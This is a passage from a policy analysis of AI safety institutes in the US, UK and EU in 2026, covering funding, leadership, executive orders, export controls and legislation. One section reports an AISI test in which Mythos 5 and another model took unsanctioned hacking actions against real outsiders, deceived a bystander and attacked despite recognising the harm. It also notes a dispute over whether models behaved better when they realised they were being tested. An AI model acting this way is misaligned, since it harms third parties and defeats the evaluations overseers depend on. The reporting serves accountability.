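In a March 2026 presentation, the institute's chief of staff listed five priorities: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026). Secure deployment comes closest to the institute's original task, but a model can be well protected against hackers and still help its own users do harm.

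### Three leaders in four months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the institute's director, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. Earlier in the year the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because it would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

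Capture theory gives a reasonable basis for worrying that Burns, as director, might go easy on Anthropic, his former employer. But officials could have addressed this by keeping him out of decisions about the company. They also kept Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI, as the institute's head of AI safety, so they evidently did not consider past work at a frontier developer disqualifying in itself.

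Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) found no stated reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). The institute still had no permanent director in November.

The institute also has much less money than its British counterpart, AISI. Transformer puts the American institute's 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. It reports that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), a story from the Associated Press, leaves out the loan and puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Both comparisons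 imply that AISI has between $80 million and $90 million a year.

Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and the American institute with none. Funding may partly explain the difference, and some American findings may be classified. Transformer's sources still rate the American institute's staff among the strongest technical experts in Washington.

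### What Executive Order 14409 set up

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that gave the most sensitive testing to other agencies. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allowed 60 days to design a process that works roughly as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks.
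2. They set a threshold on it. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They might include companies that run critical infrastructure, which could use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses before attackers get similar tools.

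The lead agencies must consult several bodies, including the Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director. The order does not name the institute.

The threshold is also not a safety standard in the sense of a level a model has to reach. A model that crosses it becomes eligible for voluntary review, and its developer can release it whatever the reviewers find. The order states that nothing in this part authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The threshold depends on cyber abilities alone, so it would not cover a model that was unremarkable at hacking but very helpful to someone making a pathogen.

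An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The cut to 30 calendar days still leaves about 21 working days, which meets the EU code's benchmark of 20. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer three and still take part. The period also ends when the trusted partners get the model, which can be before its public release. If the partners have it for a month before then, the government has an extra month to learn about it.

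The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers stayed out, if the criteria were too narrow or if the reviews were too short. It also noted that the order provided no new funding and that government systems holding sensitive details about many models could attract hackers.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that, according to a White House official, the framework had met its deadline and talks on the next steps were under way. The administration did not publish the framework. Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, since developers could train their models to do badly on known tests, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the government. These reasons apply much less to the terms of access. Unless the terms are published, outsiders cannot tell which companies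 have joined, how long the reviews last or whether officials have relaxed the terms since August.

### The halt to public evaluations

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had told the institute to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo, summarising the report, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials responsible. The institute was to keep testing and share the results within government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing.

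According to the Journal's report, the halt came amid growing concern that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed account of what a model can do might help attackers choose which one to use and what to try. But the institute could have withheld only the sensitive parts, as the British one did with its biology findings in 2024.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June. In his letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical but asked the White House to let the institute publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help American researchers and companies, and help the United States compete with China, since the institute had publicly documented security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

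This last argument seems to match what the administration allowed. On 17 July the institute released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model's cyber abilities to those of Claude Opus 4.6 and reports that its safeguards allow it to help develop software for attacks. The safeguards also block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison.

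The report on GLM-5.2 is hard to explain if the government's only concern was keeping dangerous cyber abilities secret, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The report arguably gave little away, since anyone can test GLM-5.2, whereas a report on an unreleased American model might reveal something attackers could not discover for themselves. That could justify silence about American models before their release, but not afterwards. The simplest explanation is that the administration wanted the public to hear more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones.

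The institute continues to publish methods. In October it joined the NSA (2026) and CISA in issuing advice on preparing for incidents that occur while companies train and evaluate models, which had become an urgent subject after models escaped their test environments in July. On 24 November it released the draft guidance on measuring uplift, open for comment until 22 February 2027 (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). So the institute still helps to write standards, and its work on incidents covers a kind of risk that its mandate seemed to neglect. But the public can no longer see how American models perform when the institute tests them with its methods.

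### Export controls as a test of influence

Anthropic first gave Mythos only to selected organisations, which used it to look for security weaknesses. In the second week of June it released Fable, a public version with more safeguards. Within about a week, the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the government limited Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to citizens, and Anthropic then suspended Fable 5. Anthropic may have had no quick way to check every user's citizenship.

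This was a much harsher intervention than anything in the executive order. It was also a good opportunity for the institute to have influence, because the institute belongs to the same department as the officials who run export controls, and its staff appear to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline.

Transformer's account suggests that the tests made little difference. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities and later joined technical meetings with Anthropic. But Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a contest between people with access to the president. They included Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary; Susie Wiles, the chief of staff; David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI; and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The institute again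 played only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

Three kinds of evidence would suggest that test results guided these decisions: a limit set in advance, a result above that limit before the government imposed the controls, and a better result before it relaxed them. There was no published limit, and the classified threshold was not due until August. The institute tested the model before the controls, but nobody has reported that a finding led officials to act, or that access returned because a new test had shown the model to be safer.

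The evidence that the institute had little influence is not conclusive. Most of it comes from one publication, which relied partly on anonymous sources and on earlier reporting by Politico. Officials arguing about a model's dangers may have learned about them from the institute, even if they never cited it. Political leaders also have to weigh things that tests can't measure, such as the effect on allies who lose access.

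Even so, the Commerce Department showed in June that it has about as much power over a frontier model as the nuclear regulator has over a plant. But a developer can't be sure that doing well in the institute's voluntary tests will keep the government from intervening, or that doing badly will lead it to intervene. The threat of intervention therefore gives companies a much stronger reason to stay on good terms with the White House than to make their models safer.

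### A shorter line to the president

In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. The Associated Press reported that his administration had not explained how it would monitor them. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) describes investors and founders at a San Francisco technology event as delighted with the approach.

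Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. He announced it a week after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its four leaders run national intelligence, the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon research and the federal personnel office, and they report to Trump and Wiles, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). None comes from NIST or the Commerce Department. A related order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", though the legal definition of the technology did not change. The institute therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

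On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the request.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and possibly more money. Both could happen, because a tester whom senior officials listen to has more influence over a decision like the one on Mythos, but those officials also have more chances to tell the tester which results they want.

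The institute was never legally independent, because the president could always direct the Commerce Department. Only custom kept it at a distance from the White House. The informality of the new arrangement is still a problem, because a phone call, unlike a formal instruction, may leave no document that Congress or a court can request. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders would probably not notice if someone did, because American evaluations are unpublished.

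### How much of this did industry cause?

Industry pressure could plausibly explain what the government has declined to do. Companies benefit when reviews are short and voluntary and when the government rules out licensing. Transformer reported that during the argument over Mythos, Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for terms friendlier to industry and closer to Sacks's views. But no public record shows who got the review window cut from 90 days to 30. Trump also came to office opposed to most AI regulation, and he might have ruled out licensing even if no company had asked him to.

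Industry pressure explains the institute's treatment less well. Days before the halt, OpenAI called on the government to strengthen the institute, and by August the company was also asking for more funding for it. OpenAI had its own reasons, since a well-funded federal institute with no power to punish anyone is easier for a developer to deal with than a spy agency or a dozen state regulators. Companies may also be glad when bad results stay secret. But nobody has produced evidence that developers asked for the halt, and the largest of them publicly supported a bigger role for the institute.

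Burns's removal and the controls on Mythos and Fable went against the interests of a leading developer. Under Stigler's theory, we would look for a rival that gained from the controls. Transformer lists business leaders among the people with influence but doesn't report what they asked for. The delay to GPT-5.6 hurt a second developer. The better explanation is that officials were competing to control AI policy and the administration had a quarrel with Anthropic.

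The usual defences against industry capture, such as limits on hiring from companies and more distance from developers, would therefore have done little to protect the institute in 2026, because its staff mainly needed protection from the officials above them. Cooperation with developers did not obviously cause the institute's problems, and the tests continued throughout.

Political control can also damage cooperation. Ball warns that developers will not confide in an aggressive regulator, and the same applies to a White House that is feuding with one of them. A developer in Anthropic's position might reasonably wonder whether reporting a dangerous ability would lead to help with safeguards or to export controls.

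Elected officials should make the final decision on how much risk the country accepts, and they may sometimes be stricter than the testers. But it is a problem if the same officials can also dismiss the director for political reasons and decide whether anyone sees the test results.

### Bills to put the institute in statute

Two proposals in Congress would give the institute a legal basis. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the more ambitious one, the Great American AI Act.

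| | Situation in 2026 | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | About $15 million, including a loan | $20 million | $100 million |
| Legal basis | Executive decisions | Statute | Statute |
| Location | NIST | NIST, with a study of moving it | Commerce Department, outside NIST |
| Authority | Voluntary agreements | Much the same, with a study of new powers | Would license private auditors of AI models |
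| Progress by July 2026 | Not applicable | House Science Committee considered it in late June | Not introduced |

Committee members wanted more money in the smaller bill, but Transformer reports that a procedural rule held them to a $20 million ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The larger bill's $100 million would give the American institute slightly more than AISI has. Both bills would only authorise the money, so Congress would have to appropriate it separately. The Obernolte and Trahan draft stalled because it would have overridden state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept, and its sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately.

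Some lawmakers have discussed moving the institute to the Department of Energy, State or War, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and experience with national security secrets. Moving the institute there might reduce the conflict between safety and commercial promotion, but it would probably make public evaluations rarer, and the institute would still be under the same president.

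A statute would make the institute harder to abolish and help it recruit people who want a secure job. It would not by itself make officials use the institute's findings or take the classified benchmark away from the NSA. To prevent another halt, Congress would also have to require publication, with an exception for details that would help an attacker. An explicit rule about who may change a report before release would address concern about White House interference more directly than moving the institute to another department.

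Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, told Transformer that Congress may do nothing for a while and then act suddenly after a frightening incident. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

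## What does the record of the UK institute show?

AISI, the British institute, has no statutory basis either, so ministers could close it or change its purpose without asking Parliament. But it has kept publishing its findings about American models, and for most of its existence developers have let it test their newest models before release. This arrangement came under strain in 2026, when one of AISI's tests went wrong and the White House asked American companies to hold their models back.

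### How AISI gained influence

AISI grew out of a taskforce that the government set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million, and it still has several times the budget of its American counterpart. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. AISI pays less than AI companies, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical talent into government and says it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

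AISI gives away its tools, including Inspect, its software for running tests on AI models. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. Sharing the same software makes it easier for them to repeat each other's tests. It also gives AISI some influence over standards without a seat on any committee, because its way of running a test can become the usual way. But evaluators who use Inspect don't have to agree on what score is acceptable.

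AISI is also working with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, on how to respond when AI agents cause a serious incident, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). People who deal with real attacks can teach a developer a lot about whether its model would help an attacker. AISI also has access to the top of government. It wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November (AI Security Institute, 2026), and Downing Street published the letter the next day.

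In the simple model of a voluntary scheme, these advantages raise B, the benefit a company gets from joining. They help explain why companies cooperate with a body that cannot punish them. But AISI needs the companies too. Some of its specialists presumably accept lower pay because they get to study the newest models, and they might leave if access ended.

People also move between government and the developers. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken what she called a "global lobbying role" with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder, according to the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Under capture theory, such moves are a risk, but there is no public evidence that Clifford favoured Anthropic while he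 advised the government.

AISI used to leave formal standard-setting to others, but this may be changing. In December a Foreign Office minister told MPs that AISI would publish details of new international technical standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami (UK Parliament's *USA: Anthropic* (2026)).

### From safety to security

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change.

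He seems to have been right about the most severe risks. AISI still studies loss of human control, which the American institute's newer mandate could exclude. In October 2026 the government said it would consider that risk in a cybersecurity bill. But AISI's original plan also included harms to society, and the new name and focus left less room for those.

This would matter less if another body had taken them on. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights acknowledges that the government has reduced some risks, especially to national security, but describes the law on AI as "patchy and confused". Its examples include profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic prisoners, and software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause. Many regulators deal with parts of the problem, but none coordinates the overall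 response.

AISI may not be the right body to fill that gap. Much of the harm in these examples depends on how a prison or an employer uses a system, and testing a frontier model before release would reveal little about that. Still, the country's best-equipped public testers now pay less attention to discrimination, so the change narrowed what British testing covers, at least on paper.

It is unclear how much industry influenced the change. Three days before the name change, Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The government announced the new name alongside an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. Ministers may have wanted to please both Washington and the developers, but nobody has shown that a company asked for the narrower focus.

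### Seventeen days without new models

On 9 September 2026, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called this the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

Two weeks later, on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan, a senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. The official said this was already the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

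On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest generation of models. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) names Google's Gemini 4 Argon as one of them.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was longer for Anthropic's models. Mythos 5.1 had been missing for at least 32 days when the Telegraph's report appeared.

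The American position had some basis, because a model that is good at finding software flaws becomes more dangerous each time someone else receives a copy or a login, and defenders benefit from a head start. But the administration could have let AISI test the models at the same time as American agencies, under the same security rules.

As far as anyone has reported, the White House made a request, not a legal order. A company could have refused, but it would have known that the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June. Anthropic appears to have complied. AISI therefore depends on Washington's goodwill as well as the developers', and its careful work on relations with the companies gave it little protection when the two conflicted. Despite the reversal, the White House could make another request.

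A British law would have been of limited help. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, so a duty to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain would not yet have applied. A law demanding access to models that nobody was selling in Britain would have left Anthropic with conflicting demands from two governments, and it would probably have obeyed the American one. A law could still have guaranteed that AISI tested the model before British customers got it.

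Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose making AISI less dependent on early access. They suggest that it help British testing companies to grow and do more research on verification, which means checking developers' claims about their systems. This would give AISI useful work during another interruption, but the government would not learn from it what an unreleased model can do.

Parliament has run into the same limit. METR, an American nonprofit evaluator, studied how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and a Commons committee asked the company for the unredacted report. White (2026), in a letter of 4 December titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf because the redacted passages could help its competitors. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026),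 replied the same day in a letter of the same title, asking for a confidential copy. His request is reasonable, since a committee can read a document without publishing it.

### What AISI published about its own failed test

The test that went wrong in July 2026 offers some evidence on whether AISI will publish findings that embarrass a partner. AISI had asked several models to complete a hacking exercise on a simulated network, but some of them acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deceive somebody unconnected to the test. AISI found no resulting harm.

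AISI published an incident report on 4 August, a week after its security team had noticed the problem. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI reviewed 122 runs of the exercise and found unsanctioned actions against outsiders in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. If both counts cover the same runs, the other models together misbehaved in one of 79.

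AISI also said its own choices had to some degree made the behaviour possible, because it had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It has since stopped enabling internet access by default and has improved its monitoring.

On 23 October AISI published a longer investigation, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The technical report behind it, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes how the team replayed the exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when the team asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. The team found similar but less prominent problems in other companies'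 models.

This was unwelcome news for Anthropic. AISI published it 12 days after the reports that its access had returned, though it could have kept quiet to protect the relationship. The American institute, by contrast, had published no evaluation of an American model since June.

The case is still an easy test of AISI's independence. Outsiders had been affected, so AISI could hardly have hidden the incident for long, and part of the fault was its own. Anthropic helped by publishing its own assessment on the same day, which called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested.

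A harder test would be a finding that a developer disputed and that could delay a launch. AISI has published no such finding. It may never have made one, or it may have raised one privately with a developer that then fixed the problem. Outsiders cannot tell, because AISI has no legal duty to publish what it finds.

### The law that ministers promised

Britain does not yet have the binding rules that its government planned. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After winning the election, the party made a similar commitment in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws. That November, Kyle said the government would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and make the institute more independent of ministers.

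By October 2026 the government had not introduced the bill or any similar legislation, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given it the power to make AI safety regulations, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but it had not used that power.

That summer's incidents revived the subject. On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government said it would look at how companies report serious AI incidents and near misses. In the meantime, he could do little more than tell developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

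Within days the government added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a measure to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Smith (2026) says in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and impose sanctions on those that refuse. She opposes the clause and objects that ministers introduced such a broad power at the last substantive stage for amendments, when Parliament had little time to examine it.

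If Smith's account is right, the clause would give Britain the legal threat that AISI has lacked, though perhaps not for every frontier model. She explains that the bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier when, for instance, an energy company uses its model. It might not cover a model that no essential service uses, or one that nobody in Britain has received yet. The clause would also leave ministers free to require thorough tests of every major model or never to use the power.

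### The committee's ten gaps

A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still described the lack of statutory powers for access as a gap in British law. The committee, a cross-party group of MPs, began its inquiry in October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety. It then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, followed by AISI and government officials.

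It praised AISI's work as "invaluable" but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The table matches the ten gaps the committee identified to the features of a standard they mainly affect.

| What Britain lacks | Feature mainly affected |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Level required |
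| Statutory powers for access to models | Checking |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Checking |
| Controls on training, containment and internal use | Risks covered |
| Evidence of safety before release | Checking |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Disclosure |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Consequences |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Level required |
| Adequate liability and redress | Consequences |
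| Adequate protection for whistleblowers | Disclosure |

AISI's tests already partly cover access, verification and evidence before release, but they cannot settle how much risk is acceptable or penalise a developer for exceeding it. The committee wants ministers, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks the country accepts, and it calls for a regulator separate from AISI. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the human rights committee had also asked in September for a new oversight body to regulate the whole AI supply chain.

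No British regulator could close all of the gaps. "Irreversible release" includes publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do. Britain could forbid a company to do this from London, but it could not stop a company in Beijing, and people in Britain could still download that company's model. The committee accepts that most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction and has asked for evidence on an international convention.

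### The case against acting alone

On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argued on the BBC against a British law to slow frontier AI. Companies build the most advanced models first in the United States and then, after a delay, in China. He said a legal step that lost Britain access to them would be "counterproductive" and that "this is not something any one country could pass a law for" (Faisal, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, 2026). He also rejected mandatory outside testing before release, preferring to rely on each sector's regulators (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026). He spoke after a week of warnings from the prime minister and MI6, the foreign intelligence service (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026).

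The danger he describes is real. Britain is a much smaller market than the United States or the EU, so a developer could skip it at little cost. British companies and hospitals would then lose useful tools, and defenders would have older software than their attackers.

Smith cites figures from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. She blames regulatory friction. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so some of the delays there must have other causes, such as privacy rules or companies' own launch plans. If the EU's AI Act explained the whole difference, which is unlikely, similar rules in Britain would lead developers to delay or withhold about four more models in every hundred. That is a modest loss unless the missing models are the best ones, though rules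 stricter than the EU's could have a larger effect.

The events of September also count against Reynolds's argument, because avoiding regulation did not secure access for British testers or customers. AISI lost early access to American models when Britain had no such law, and Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations.

His argument applies best to rules that delay a launch. It applies much less to protecting whistleblowers or reporting incidents, since a company could do both without delaying a release. Even compulsory testing might add little burden for developers that already give AISI their models, as long as the law set a short time limit for the tests.

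Reynolds's statement could also weaken the voluntary tests by making a law seem less likely. The government's clause had made one seem more likely in October, but in December Reynolds, a senior minister, said on television that testing would not be mandatory. If he meant only that Britain would not test every model by law, ministers could still keep the new powers in reserve for a developer that refuses to cooperate, but they would need to say so for the threat to work.

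### Should AISI become the regulator?

Giving AISI legal powers would be the quickest way to get a competent regulator. Few people can test a frontier model well, and two public bodies would have to compete for them with each other and with companies that pay more. A separate regulator without enough specialists could miss a danger, as the American aviation regulator did with the 737 MAX. A single body could also act on a bad test result the same day, without first persuading another agency.

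The main drawback would be that companies would be less willing to show the design and weaknesses of their safeguards to people who could fine them. AISI could demand documents by law, but compelling engineers to explain what worries them would be harder. This is a prediction, since nobody has compared how much developers tell AISI with how much they tell a regulator that can punish them.

The July incident is a more concrete argument for keeping AISI separate from the regulator. If AISI had been the regulator, it would have had to investigate models' misconduct in a test that its own decisions had made more dangerous. AISI handled the matter openly, but regulation should not depend on the regulator choosing to do so. A body that had approved a model would also have a reason to play down later evidence that the model was unsafe.

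Separation also has a weakness, because AISI might rarely report a developer whose next model it hoped to test, much as the American nuclear industry's own inspectors rarely reported a plant to the regulator. Parliament could deal with this by requiring AISI to pass on the results of a fixed set of tests, while letting it keep its joint research with companies confidential unless it discovered an urgent danger. This would not completely separate the two kinds of work, because the same staff might do both and developers would know that.

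On balance, a separate regulator looks better for Britain, provided that it has some testers of its own and a legal right to AISI's results. It would cost more, and hiring would be slow. It would also have little to enforce until ministers decided how much risk a model may pose, which is the first of the committee's ten gaps. AISI can measure whether a model helps somebody attack a hospital's network, but ministers have not said what result would be bad enough to keep that model off the market.

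## How has the EU turned a text negotiated with industry into law?

The European Union already has most of the powers that British ministers are still considering. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce their risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't. But the Act leaves most of the details to other documents. For these models, independent experts wrote the details into a code of practice after long consultation with the developers. A standards committee with many members from industry is still writing the details for other AI systems.

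### An institute that enforces a law

The Commission set up the EU AI Office in 2024. The office represents the EU in the international network of AI safety institutes. Unlike its American and British counterparts, it also enforces a law. It therefore does both jobs that the British committee of MPs wanted to give to separate bodies.

The office has few people for this. Pisonero Hernández, writing for the news service Agence Europe, reported that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began.

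The office also has outside help. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a separate Advisory Forum (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Most of the panel's members work in academia, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the forum elected two co-chairs in November, one for commercial and one for non-commercial views. Industry can therefore argue its case formally in the forum, and the panel can give technical advice without representing anyone.

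### Duties, powers and fines

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also add models below the threshold. The developer of such a model must:

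1. notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold;
2. evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its faults;
3. assess and reduce its systemic risks;
4. record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
5. protect the model, and the hardware it runs on, against theft and attack.

The risks include weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The American institute's mandate covers a narrower range of risks.

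But the Act does not specify which tests a developer must run or what result is bad enough to stop a release. The working paper *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the EU was then the only jurisdiction that required such evaluations, although no standards existed for doing them well. Rewording a test's questions could substantially change the result. The paper called for a group of independent researchers to write and update evaluation standards. Without such standards, a developer can meet the duty to evaluate by choosing a test that its model will pass.

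The Commission's powers are much closer to the full pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite described. It can ask for documents, evaluate the model, order the developer to reduce a risk, and finally restrict the model or take it off the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

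The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a regulation from July 2026, governs how the Commission evaluates models. Officials can demand a model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. They can ask for at least as much access as the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. On paper, these powers go well beyond what the voluntary agreements have secured.

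The Commission can also appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but does not choose one, which avoids the main fault of the audits in Gujarat. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. Nobody has yet reported the Commission using any of these evaluation powers.

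### What a developer gains by signing the code

The code of practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. A developer that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance with the Act another way, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

Signatories to the code get less paperwork and more certainty about what the AI Office will accept. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

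But the code does not give developers a presumption of conformity, the main legal benefit of a harmonised standard. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk, and follows a harmonised standard on accuracy. An authority must presume that the software meets the matching requirement in the Act unless it has evidence to the contrary. A developer that follows the code lacks this protection, though the AI Office would need a good reason to reject a method the Commission has endorsed.

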